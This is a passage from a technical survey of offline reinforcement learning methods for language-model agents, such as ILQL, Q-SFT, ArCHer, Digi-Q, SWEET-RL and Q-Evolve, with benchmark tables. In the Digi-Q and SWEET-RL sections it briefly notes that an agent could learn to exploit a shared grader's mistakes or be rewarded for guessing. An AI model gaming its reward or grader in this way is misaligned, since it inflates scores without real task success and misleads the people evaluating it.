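Training a policy with exponential weights computed from the same values scored, at best, within 0.4 points of ILQL, but its results varied six times as much. Snell and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients from the weights. ILQL avoids those gradients by adjusting the cloned model's token probabilities during generation.

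CHAI, a 2022 method that applies conservative Q-learning to whole messages, matched ILQL's performance when well tuned, but generating alternative messages for training took over 30 hours. CHAI also took 12 seconds per conversation, compared with 5 for ILQL, because it generates several candidate messages and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

Comparing best scores slightly favours ILQL, because it had twelve combinations of settings to choose from and filtered cloning had three cut-offs. Scores differ so little between settings that this choice could not explain ILQL's 1.9-point lead over filtered cloning, but it could account for some of its 0.3-point lead over the single-step method.

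### The LMRL-Gym comparison

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on more tasks in *LMRL Gym*, a benchmark of eight text games and simulated conversations. The Monte Carlo method in the table trains a network to predict, at each token, the total reward in the rest of the recorded trajectory. It then uses these predictions to adjust the clone, as ILQL does. PPO, a standard online algorithm, is included for comparison. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recordings and 100 is the highest possible.

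| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House navigation, position shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, position hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
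| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL beat filtered cloning on every task except Car Dealer, in which the agent negotiates a sale. The simpler Monte Carlo method outscored ILQL in the chess endgames and in all three conversation tasks, where it also beat both plain and filtered cloning. Hong and colleagues later cited this benchmark as evidence that offline reinforcement learning does not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning on dialogue, but the results support that only for ILQL on Car Dealer, where it led plain cloning by less than two points.

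Filtering did particularly badly in the chess endgames, where it halved the clone's score. Winning there depends heavily on the opponent's mistakes, so many of the retained games were probably lucky wins.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that Q-learning is harder to scale to tasks with complex language. Another likely reason is that conversations, unlike positions in a maze, seldom recur. ILQL therefore has fewer chances to combine parts of different recorded conversations, while errors in its estimates still spread backwards from token to token. The Monte Carlo method avoids this spread of errors by predicting the recorded outcome directly.

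### Turning Q-learning into supervised fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues attribute ILQL's difficulties to two features of its design. First, the new heads begin with random weights, so value learning uses the pretrained model's internal representations but discards its learned probabilities. Second, each of the heads' estimates is fitted to other estimates that are also changing. The researchers cite evidence that such regression becomes less stable as networks grow.

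Their method, Q-SFT, stores the values in the model's ordinary token probabilities. Let $p_\theta$ be those probabilities and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the size of the vocabulary. The loss for a recorded token is

$$-\,w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) - \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{a' \ne a} \log p_\theta(a' \mid s), \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s')}.$$

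This is ordinary cloning when $w$ is 1, but a lower $w$ spreads the rest of the probability equally over all the other tokens. Total rewards must be at most 1 so that $w$ stays between 0 and 1. The target still changes during training because $p_{\bar\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model, but it now acts as a weight in a cross-entropy loss. Hong and colleagues expect this to be more stable than regression.

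In the failing-test example, $w$ averages 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. The trained probability of each action is then almost exactly its share in the recordings times its value, which gives 0.30, 0.24 and 0.01. The remaining 0.45, the failure rate, spreads thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing by the shares recovers the values, which is why $w$ contains a division by $\pi_\beta$. Hong and colleagues prove that, for every action whose value is not negligible,

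$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; p_\theta(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy. The probabilities never overestimate an action, so they have pessimism built in.

The bound does not guarantee that better actions get higher numbers. In the example, B is the best action, but its probability of 0.24 is below A's 0.30. This affects the final agent, which multiplies the clone's probabilities by $e^{p_\theta/\lambda}$ without dividing by $\pi_\beta$. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the agent would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 68% if it used the true values. At very low temperatures, it would always choose A and succeed only 50% of the time. The distortion is largest where the demonstrators rarely chose the best option and disappears where nearly every recording continues with the same token.

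Q-SFT still did well in experiments. On WebShop, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, trained on recordings from GPT-3.5, scored 0.63 with Q-SFT and 0.55 with supervised fine-tuning. Prompting GPT-3.5 gave 0.60. On ALFWorld, Hong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6, a model that reads text and images, on 10,000 recorded attempts, 34% of which had succeeded.

| ALFWorld task (% solved) | Supervised fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
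|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 38 | 28 | 39 |
| Examine an object | 15 | 7 | 21 |
| Clean and place | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Heat and place | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| Cool and place | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Move two objects | 18 | 15 | 21 |

ILQL did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four of the six task types. Q-SFT's clearest gains were on cleaning and cooling, where the fine-tuned model never succeeded. Its other leads are small and could be due to chance, which shifts a success rate by several points over 100 test runs.

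The results in language games only partly fit the diagnosis. In Wordle, ILQL did as well as Q-SFT (−2.08 against −2.11, with −3.81 for fine-tuning), but both started from random weights, so there was no pretraining to lose. Twenty Questions used a pretrained model, and ILQL still beat fine-tuning by three points. When Hong and colleagues cut the Twenty Questions data to a tenth and used larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL, as one would expect if Q-SFT retains more of what the model learned in pretraining.

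None of these comparisons includes filtered cloning. Two thirds of the ALFWorld attempts ended in failure, so removing them before cloning might have achieved a good part of Q-SFT's gain. In LMRL-Gym, filtering alone raised the clone's score in Twenty Questions from 57.1 to 77.1.

### What small models leave open

Apart from LLaVA-1.6, all the language models in these experiments were from the GPT-2 family, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The results are good evidence of how the algorithms compare when the policy is weak, but are much less informative about how much the algorithms would improve a current agent.

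A small clone can gain more from a value function because it makes mistakes that a larger model would avoid without training on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues found that GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 95.7 in Twenty Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, higher than every trained model. It may have helped GPT-4 that GPT-3.5 generated the original data for both games. GPT-4 did badly at chess and Wordle.

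The actions were also short, such as a single question or move, but current agents often write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before a command. ILQL's discount of 0.99 per token would reduce a reward 500 tokens later to 0.7% of its value. Even with the discount set to 1, each estimate depends on a chain of hundreds of others. Keeping three copies of the network in memory is easy with GPT-2 but difficult with a 32-billion-parameter model.

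### Using the model's own scores as values

Two methods from 2025 and one from 2026 avoid the extra heads and the chain of estimates, but they remain unusual. Most training of language models still relies on fresh samples from the current model. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible actions is enormous, rewards are sparse and tasks are long.

A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the logit, and let

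$$v_\ell(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log \pi_\ell(a \mid s) = \ell(s,a) - v_\ell(s).$$

Adding the same number to every logit in a situation changes $v_\ell$ but not the probabilities. Training can therefore choose this number so that the logits also store the value of the situation.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) turn this into a training method in *ShiQ*. As in the preference loss, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy. With the discount set to 1, the best policy at that price satisfies, at every token $t$ of every possible trajectory,

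$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big) = \sum_{k \ge t} \left(r_k - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\ell(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\right).$$

The left side is the value of the situation. The right side is the remaining reward minus a penalty for every departure from the reference along the way. ShiQ minimises the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all tokens.

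In the failing-test example, let the reference be a perfect clone and set $\beta$ to 0.25. The best policy then chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.62 and 0.01. For B, the right side is $0.8 - 0.25\ln(0.62/0.3) \approx 0.62$. A and C also give 0.62, because their lower probabilities offset their lower rewards. The equation holds for both good and bad actions, so a recording of either can help find the policy, and nobody has to know how likely the demonstrator was to choose that action.

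Subtracting $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ensures that training changes nothing when all rewards are zero. Without this shift, training would change the model to correct arbitrary values that pretraining left in the logits. Summing to the end of the trajectory lets the final reward reach every token in one update, whereas looking only one token ahead would take as many updates as there are tokens to carry the reward back to the beginning.

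Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ offline with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, including on conversations from BFCL in which the agent makes several function calls. ShiQ earned more reward than a multi-turn version of DPO and a method that compares the total rewards of two trajectories, but it had the advantage of training on the reward for each turn. In a small grid world where the agent could collect 4 points on the way and 3 at the end, only the agent trained with ShiQ consistently collected both. With a single reward per answer, ShiQ did about as well as the trajectory comparison. The main experiments don't compare ShiQ with cloning, so it is unclear how much the rewards added.

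Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a single equation per trajectory in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM). Their loss is

$$\left(v_\theta(s_1) + \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. They prove that minimising it leads to a near-optimal policy with data from any source, provided that coverage is good enough. The required coverage concerns single situations and actions, which looks much easier to satisfy than coverage of entire trajectories.

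This guarantee is weaker for agents for two reasons. When the situation is the full history, covering the last situation already means covering the whole trajectory, so the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment. If a website randomly times out, some of the squared error comes from luck. The loss has no separate value for the situation after the timeout, so training can reduce the error by making the actions in lucky runs more likely and those in unlucky runs less likely.

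*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out another flaw in TBRM. It lacks ShiQ's shift, so it changes the model even when every reward is zero. The paper's method, ReVal, subtracts $v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_1)$, which makes its loss the same as ShiQ's equation at the first token. ReVal also stores the model's 5,120 most recent attempts and trains on each about twice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReVal averaged 45.6% over seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, compared with 42.3% for TBRM and 43.4% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReVal averaged 39.6%, TBRM 36.9% and GRPO 38.4%.

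These results come from online training. TBRM's experiments used fresh attempts at every step, and ReVal's stored attempts came from slightly older versions of the same model. Both resemble the model's current output, whereas recordings by a person or a different model may contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns very low probability. Of the three methods, only ShiQ has results on a fixed set of agent trajectories.

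Wang and colleagues' analysis of failures is also relevant to recorded data. When an attempt earns a reward of 0, the loss pulls the model back towards the reference instead of pushing it away from the failed answer. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference, a failure has no effect. The loss penalizes a failed attempt's actions only after successes in the same situation have raised the value term. Subtracting the average reward of several attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward gave the best results, while scoring failures as −1 could make the model worse.

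### Demonstrations that carry no reward

Many recordings have no outcome label. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the missing rewards by assuming that the demonstrators were pursuing them. Its soft Q-learning form assumes that they chose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Wang and colleagues draw on a 2025 result, which they credit to Li and others, that the logits of a model trained to predict the next token are already such Q values.

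One can then run the Q-learning equation backwards. If the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next situation, the reward must be

$$\hat{r}(s_t,a_t) = \ell(s_t,a_t) - v_\ell(s_{t+1}) = \log \pi_\ell(a_t \mid s_t) + v_\ell(s_t) - v_\ell(s_{t+1}).$$

Every token gets a reward without anyone labelling anything. When one adds the rewards over a trajectory, the $v_\ell$ terms in the middle cancel. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

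$$\sum_t \hat{r}(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi_\ell(\tau) + v_\ell(s_1),$$

where $\pi_\ell(\tau)$ is the product of the clone's probabilities for the recorded tokens. For a given instruction, the inferred reward therefore ranks trajectories by how likely the clone is to produce them.

In the failing-test example, it ranks A first, with $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.5$, ahead of B with −1.2 and C with −2.3. An agent that maximised it would always choose A and succeed 50% of the time. An agent that also kept its choices as varied as the demonstrators' would reproduce the clone and succeed 55% of the time. The demonstrators chose A out of habit, and the method cannot distinguish habit from good judgement without outcomes.

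The inferred reward is more useful when added to real rewards. ReVal's reward for each token combines the task reward, divided by $\beta$, with the reference model's log-probability and a correction that does not change which policy is best. A developer with many unlabelled recordings and a few labelled ones could apply this by cloning all of them to obtain the reference model and then training on the outcomes of the labelled ones.

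## Scoring whole steps with a separate critic

A critic that values whole steps chains together far fewer estimates than one that values tokens. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 20 steps of 150 tokens each and receives a single reward of at most 1 at the end. If each pass over the data carries the reward back by one action, the reward reaches the first action after 20 passes when actions are steps and after 3,000 when they are tokens. Errors also add up along the chain. If each estimate adds an error of 0.001 upward, the first action's value ends up 0.02 too high with steps and 3 too high with tokens, which is three times the maximum reward.

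*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) found that ILQL, the token-level method from the previous section, took more than ten days to converge on one task, while filtered cloning took less than a day. The paper also derives worst-case bounds on the squared error of the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger than the bound for a whole-step critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6. Valuing whole steps doesn't require better coverage, because a trajectory contains the same text however one divides it into actions.

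A critic that scores whole steps cannot compare every possible step. A token-level critic rates the entire vocabulary in one pass, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{511}$ different messages of 100 tokens. A step-level critic therefore takes one complete message as input and returns one number, and a policy has to propose the messages to compare. If the policy writes the best step 10% of the time, 16 proposals include it with a probability of 81%, but this falls to 15% if the policy writes it only 1% of the time. Proposals also bring back the problem of untried actions, since nobody has executed them and the critic can judge them only by their resemblance to recorded ones.

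### Two levels of learning

ArCHer learns at two levels. At the upper level, the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a whole message $a$ by moving the estimate towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. To avoid a maximum over messages, it fits $V(s)$ to the average $Q$ of messages that the current policy writes in situation $s$. At the lower level, the language model chooses the tokens of one message and, when it finishes, receives the message's advantage, $Q - V$, as a reward. Because this reward comes from the critic, the lower level needs no environment.

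Most of the experiments were online and used a GPT-2 policy with about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many conversations as PPO. Zhou and colleagues also ran a small comparison on a fixed dataset for the same game. The agent loses a point for each question that does not identify the hidden word, so a score of −20 means it never succeeds.

| Offline training | Average return |
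|---|---|
| Cloning | −16.8 |
| Filtered cloning | −15.4 |
| Critic with policy gradient | −20 |
| Critic with policy gradient and a cloning loss | −15.3 |
| Critic with exponential weights on recorded messages | −14.1 |
| The same, with a plain average instead of an expectile for $V$ | −14.5 |

The online recipe failed completely, because a policy gradient can move the model towards any message the critic overrates. Exponential weights, which only reinforce recorded messages, beat filtered cloning by 1.3 questions, and 0.9 of that remained with the plain average. This gain comes from the critic, since the policy did not train on any extra messages.

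### Digi-Q: choosing among sampled actions

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a step-level critic for an agent that operates an Android phone. The agent reads an instruction and a screenshot, then taps at a pair of coordinates or types text. After each step, Gemini 1.5 Pro evaluates whether the agent has completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The recordings are of AutoUI, an existing 1-billion-parameter agent, making 1,296 attempts at web-shopping tasks and 1,008 at general tasks. Training used no further interaction with the phone.

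The critic builds on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that takes text and images as input. As released, the model often failed to predict what a tap would lead to. A critic built on its features may ignore the action and value only the screen, giving every candidate action on that screen the same score.

Bai and colleagues therefore prepared the features first, by training LLaVA to predict, yes or no, whether an action would substantially change the screen. A program can get the correct answers from the recordings by measuring the difference between consecutive screenshots, so this step needs no rewards or human labels.

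They then froze LLaVA and fed its internal representation of the yes/no answer into a small network, together with features from smaller image and text encoders. Only the small network, about 1% of the model's size, learned $Q$ from the recorded steps, using the same targets as ArCHer. When they instead trained an entire 3-billion-parameter model this way, more computation eventually made the critic less accurate.

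To train the policy, they sampled 16 possible actions $a_1, \ldots, a_{16}$ for each recorded screen from the AutoUI model. The policy imitates the one with the highest value, provided that it is better than average:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a^*) > V(s)\}\,\log \pi(a^* \mid s)\Big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{i \le 16} Q(s,a_i).$$

In practice, the advantage also had to exceed a small threshold, which was 0.05 for the shopping tasks. The 16 actions are never executed, so they require computation but no time on the phone.

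The main comparison is with DigiRL, an earlier method from the same group. DigiRL's offline stage learns only $V$, the value of each screen, and gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than $V$ predicted. It can therefore learn about only one action per screen, from an outcome that partly reflects luck. The table shows the means and standard deviations of three runs on 96 test instructions per task set.

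| Method (% solved) | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, source of the recordings | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Filtered cloning | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 43.8 ± 1.7 |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 ± 4.7 | 47.6 ± 4.2 |
| Digi-Q | 71.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.1 |
| DigiRL, online | 74.5 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Digi-Q beat offline DigiRL by 10 to 12 points and roughly matched the version of DigiRL that could keep trying things on the phone. Filtered cloning alone achieved about 60% of Digi-Q's improvement over AutoUI. However, the same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so an agent that learned to exploit the model's mistakes would score well on both.

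### Whether the critic or the sampling helped

Bai and colleagues varied the critic and the policy training separately on the web-shopping tasks.

| Critic | Training of the policy | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Imitate the best of 16 samples | 58.0 |
| Full | Exponential weights on the recorded action | 19.4 |
| Full | Policy gradient on the recorded action | 37.5 |
| Smaller image and text encoders only | Imitate the best of 16 samples | 47.6 |
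| LLaVA without the yes/no training | Imitate the best of 16 samples | 31.9 |
| Predicts the recorded final outcome | Imitate the best of 16 samples | 37.5 |

Digi-Q needs both its prepared features and its sampled actions. An agent trained with the full critic but only on the recorded actions, using exponential weights, did no better than AutoUI's 25.0%. With 16 sampled actions but unprepared features, the agent was only 7 points better than AutoUI. Results improved steadily as the number of sampled actions rose from 1 to 16.

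The failure of exponential weights is surprising because they did best in ArCHer's offline test. The reason may be that the critic's advantages were very small, which the team mentions when explaining why the policy gradient needed four times as many passes over the data. When advantages are small, the exponential weights are all close to 1, so training amounts to copying AutoUI, including its failures.

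Learning step by step also beat predicting the recorded outcome by 20 points, whereas outcome prediction had done better in LMRL-Gym's conversation tasks. This is likely because the critic receives only the instruction, the last two screenshots and the previous action instead of the full history. Many attempts pass through nearly the same home screen or search page, so the critic can combine what followed in each of them. Stitching depends on this overlap, which full conversation histories lack. The short input would be a handicap in tasks where the right action depends on something the agent read ten screens earlier.

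### SWEET-RL: a critic with access to the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that is available during training but not when the agent works. In its programming task, an agent starts with a rough description of a Python function and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model plays the user and answers from a reference program that the agent never receives. The reward is 1 if the agent's code passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

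All training data was offline. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 15,000 conversations about programming and another 6,000 about designing web pages. The programming critic starts as a copy of the same model with the reference program $c$ in its input. It scores the message $a_t$, which has $L$ tokens, by

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)},$$

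where $o_t$ is the conversation so far. Training takes two conversations about the same task and raises the summed scores of the better one relative to those of the worse one, with the same logistic loss as DPO. The critic thus learns advantages directly, without first estimating values.

The policy then samples 16 messages at each point of the recorded conversations. The method trains the policy with DPO on pairs of these messages, with the preferred message drawn at random from the better-scoring half and the rejected one from the other half. The policy's input does not include the reference program, and the simulated user does not answer any of the new messages.

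| Training on the 8B model's conversations (% solved) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| Filtered cloning | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 34.4 | 41.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 45.6 |

The smaller model ended up solving 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. The benefit of rewards is clearer in the larger model's results, because its demonstrator was much weaker than it was. Copying the demonstrator's successes made the larger model worse, but learning from comparisons between good and bad conversations improved it by up to 10.6 points.

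SWEET-RL's advantage over trajectory-level DPO depends on giving the critic the hidden information. Without the reference program in the critic's input, the 8-billion-parameter agent solved 31.2%, less than with trajectory-level DPO, which uses no critic. This version sampled just as many messages, so extra sampling cannot explain SWEET-RL's gain. Replacing the critic's log-probabilities with a newly initialised output layer lowered the score to 36.2%, and leaving out the division by $L$ led to ever shorter messages and a score of 3.6%. With only 3,000 conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than trajectory-level DPO, because the critic needs enough data to become reliable.

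Asking a model to judge is a weaker substitute for a trained critic. Zhou and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the reference program and had it pick the best message without further training. This helped only slightly, and length and formatting often skewed the model's choices.

A critic that knows the answer may also reward guessing. Suppose an agent can either guess an unstated requirement and succeed 60% of the time, or ask about it and succeed 90% of the time. The critic ranks a correct guess above a question and a question above a wrong guess. Guessing then wins 60% of the comparisons, so the preference loss favours it even though asking succeeds more often. The overall gains suggest that this was not a serious problem here, perhaps because the requirements were hard to guess. For many developers, the larger obstacle is that ordinary logs don't contain the reference solution this critic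 needs.

### Q-Evolve: scoring recorded steps only

*Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring untried actions. Its method, Q-Evolve, first clones expert demonstrations and runs the clone on the training tasks. It then combines the expert's trajectories with the clone's and trains the critic and the policy on this fixed set. The expert trajectories ensure that the data contain successes, and the clone's attempts show the mistakes it makes. After each round, the improved agent collects new attempts.

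The environment's text responses provide some extra rewards for training the critic. A rule subtracts 0.3 for a badly formatted action, 0.2 for an invalid one and 0.1 for one that changes nothing. The critic uses implicit Q-learning, which fits values to recorded actions only, with a larger weight on informative steps. PaperNotes, in a summary of the paper, gives the weight of step $t$ in a trajectory of $T$ steps as

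$$w_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{T} + d\right) + \frac{1}{2},$$

where $d$ is 1 if the trajectory ended with a reward and 0 if it did not. The last step of a success has a weight of 1.5 and the last step of a failure a weight of 1. This makes learning from rare rewards more stable, but it biases the critic where luck matters. If the same final action succeeds half of the time, the weighted average puts its value at 0.6. In a deterministic environment such as ALFWorld, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so this bias does not arise.

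Q-Evolve scores each recorded step by how the estimated value changes afterwards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\gamma A_{t+1}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later changes in value count toward a step's advantage. For example, if a successful attempt has three steps that start from situations with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, then with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ the advantages are 0.225, −0.15 and 0.7. The second step gets a negative score even though the attempt succeeded, because that step led to a worse situation. The calculation leaves out the rule-based penalties so that the scores stay tied to the real task.

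The policy then learns from these scores by maximising the average, over all recorded steps, of

$$\min(\eta_t A_t,\; \bar\eta_t A_t),$$

with a penalty for divergence from a reference model. The ratio $\eta_t$ compares the recorded step's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy from before the update, and $\bar\eta_t$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ to $1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$. Once a good step's ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$, or a bad step's falls below $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$, that step no longer pushes the policy further. Since $\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ is the larger of the two, the policy can move further away from bad steps than towards good ones.

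The main results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. *QLASS* (2025), the closest competitor, estimates step values and uses them to guide the agent's search during a task. ETO trains on pairs of trajectories.

| Average reward (out of 100) | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Filtered cloning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
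| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Q-Evolve | 70.5 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 90.7 | 89.6 |

The large gains are in ALFWorld, while the lead over QLASS in WebShop is only 0.2 points. The first three rows are identical to the scores Song and colleagues published in 2024, so small gaps from those rows could reflect differences in setup. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern with the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Q-Evolve improved on cloning, raising the score from 63.3 to 71.1 in WebShop, from 57.0 to 82.4 on new ScienceWorld tasks and from 80.6 to 90.3 on new ALFWorld tasks.

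Q-Evolve is partly online, but it needs little interaction. In ALFWorld, it reached a score of about 90 with roughly 20,000 environment steps, compared with 600,000 for QLASS. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one round with 13,000 steps gave 87.3 on new ALFWorld tasks, while cloning followed by PPO reached 77.6 with 320,000 steps.

The method does not sample alternative actions, so its gain must come from the data and from how the critic's scores shape training. The PaperNotes summary lists variants tested after one round in ALFWorld.

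| Variant | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| Without the rule-based penalties | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Without the step weights in the critic | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| With one-step advantages | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Exponential weights instead of the clipped objective | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Critic used only to choose among the clone's actions at test time | 58.6 | 59.0 |

Using the critic's scores as exponential weights barely improved on filtered cloning. Most of the gain appeared only when training could also lower the probability of steps with negative advantages. Exponential weights also failed in Digi-Q. These results suggest that knowing which recorded steps were bad helps more than ranking the good ones more finely.

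Choosing among sampled actions worked well in Digi-Q, which seems to contradict the last row. Both critics had to judge actions that nobody had tried, but Digi-Q's candidates were mostly taps on a screen, drawn from the same model that made the recordings, and its features had been prepared to capture what an action does. Q-Evolve's critic was fitted partly to an expert's trajectories, and choosing by its scores at every step may lead the agent into situations absent from the data, where the scores are less reliable.

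### When the agent writes invalid actions

A whole-step score is too imprecise if the agent mainly struggles to write commands that the environment can parse. For example, if a recorded web agent writes `click('23')`, which has the right format but names the wrong button, a low score for the whole step discourages the format as well as the choice of button.

Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM Q-Learning*, therefore keep the critic at the level of tokens. They worked with small models that read images and text, which often produced invalid commands even in simple card games. Instead of training a separate critic, they add a second output layer to the agent's own model to estimate $Q$ for every token. Training copies a recorded token $a$ after the text $h$ only if

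$$Q(h,a) > \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h)\,Q(h,a') + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold, usually 0. In the example, the filter can keep the tokens that form the command and drop the number 23. Invalid commands also earn a penalty, so the critic learns to value correct syntax before the agent has ever completed a task.

Most of the critic's estimates are meaningless at the start of training. In the card games, Grigsby and colleagues therefore first set $\beta$ to minus infinity, which makes the method plain cloning, and raised it to 0 after a few hundred updates. The initial data combined random but correctly formatted moves with the base models' poor attempts. Cloning quickly taught the agents the syntax, and the filter then raised their success rate to at least that of an earlier method that used online PPO. The agents reached this level offline, and the later online stage only maintained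 it. An alternative that directly maximised $Q$ failed because the estimates were unreliable for tokens absent from the data.

The hardest offline test used 340,000 recorded actions from 27 web tasks that involve clicking. Four models produced the data, and the team deliberately made part of it worse by starting some replies with random commands. Filtered training brought MoonDream2, a 1.9-billion-parameter model and the weakest of the vision models, closer to the performance of xLAM, a larger model built for tool use. The method samples no alternative actions during offline training, so any advantage over plain cloning comes from using the critic to select which recorded tokens to copy. In BabyAI, a grid world with a small set of valid commands, the same method started without any recordings. Occasional random valid moves provided actions to copy, and the agent's success rate rose to nearly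 100%, but this required online interaction throughout.

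## Keeping a language model stable during offline training

Training updates can damage a model even when the labels are accurate and the critic is good. Importance weights, which correct for old data, can become extremely large, and training on failed examples can push probabilities down without limit. The policy can also drift to actions that the data don't cover, or lose abilities that the training did not target. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from mathematics tasks, where a model writes one long answer, and from data that an earlier version of the same model produced.

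### Importance ratios that explode or vanish

An importance ratio is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Weighting recorded data by these ratios corrects for the difference between the two policies, but the ratio for a trajectory is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A trajectory of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ if every token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely.

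A few trajectories then dominate the average. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For trajectories of 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is roughly $e^{-10}$ times the number of trajectories, so 100,000 trajectories carry about as much information as five.

This fault appears in the training curves as a rising or spiking gradient norm. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports such a rise when training Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics with full importance ratios. The final accuracy was good because a standard cap on the size of each update hid the problem. With a much looser cap and data in which 60% of the answers were wrong, training raised the share of unusable solutions from 12% to 31%. The gradient norm is therefore worth recording before the cap is applied.

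Common remedies replace the full product with something less variable, and each adds a bias.

| Weight on a token's gradient | Bias |
|---|---|
| Product of all ratios up to that token | None, but the variance is usually too high |
| The token's own ratio | Ignores whether the new policy would reach the same history |
| The token's own ratio, with clipping | The same, and drops tokens that have already moved too far |
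| The token's own ratio times the smallest earlier ratio | Lets one earlier token stand for the whole history |
| No ratio | Treats old data as if the new policy had produced them |

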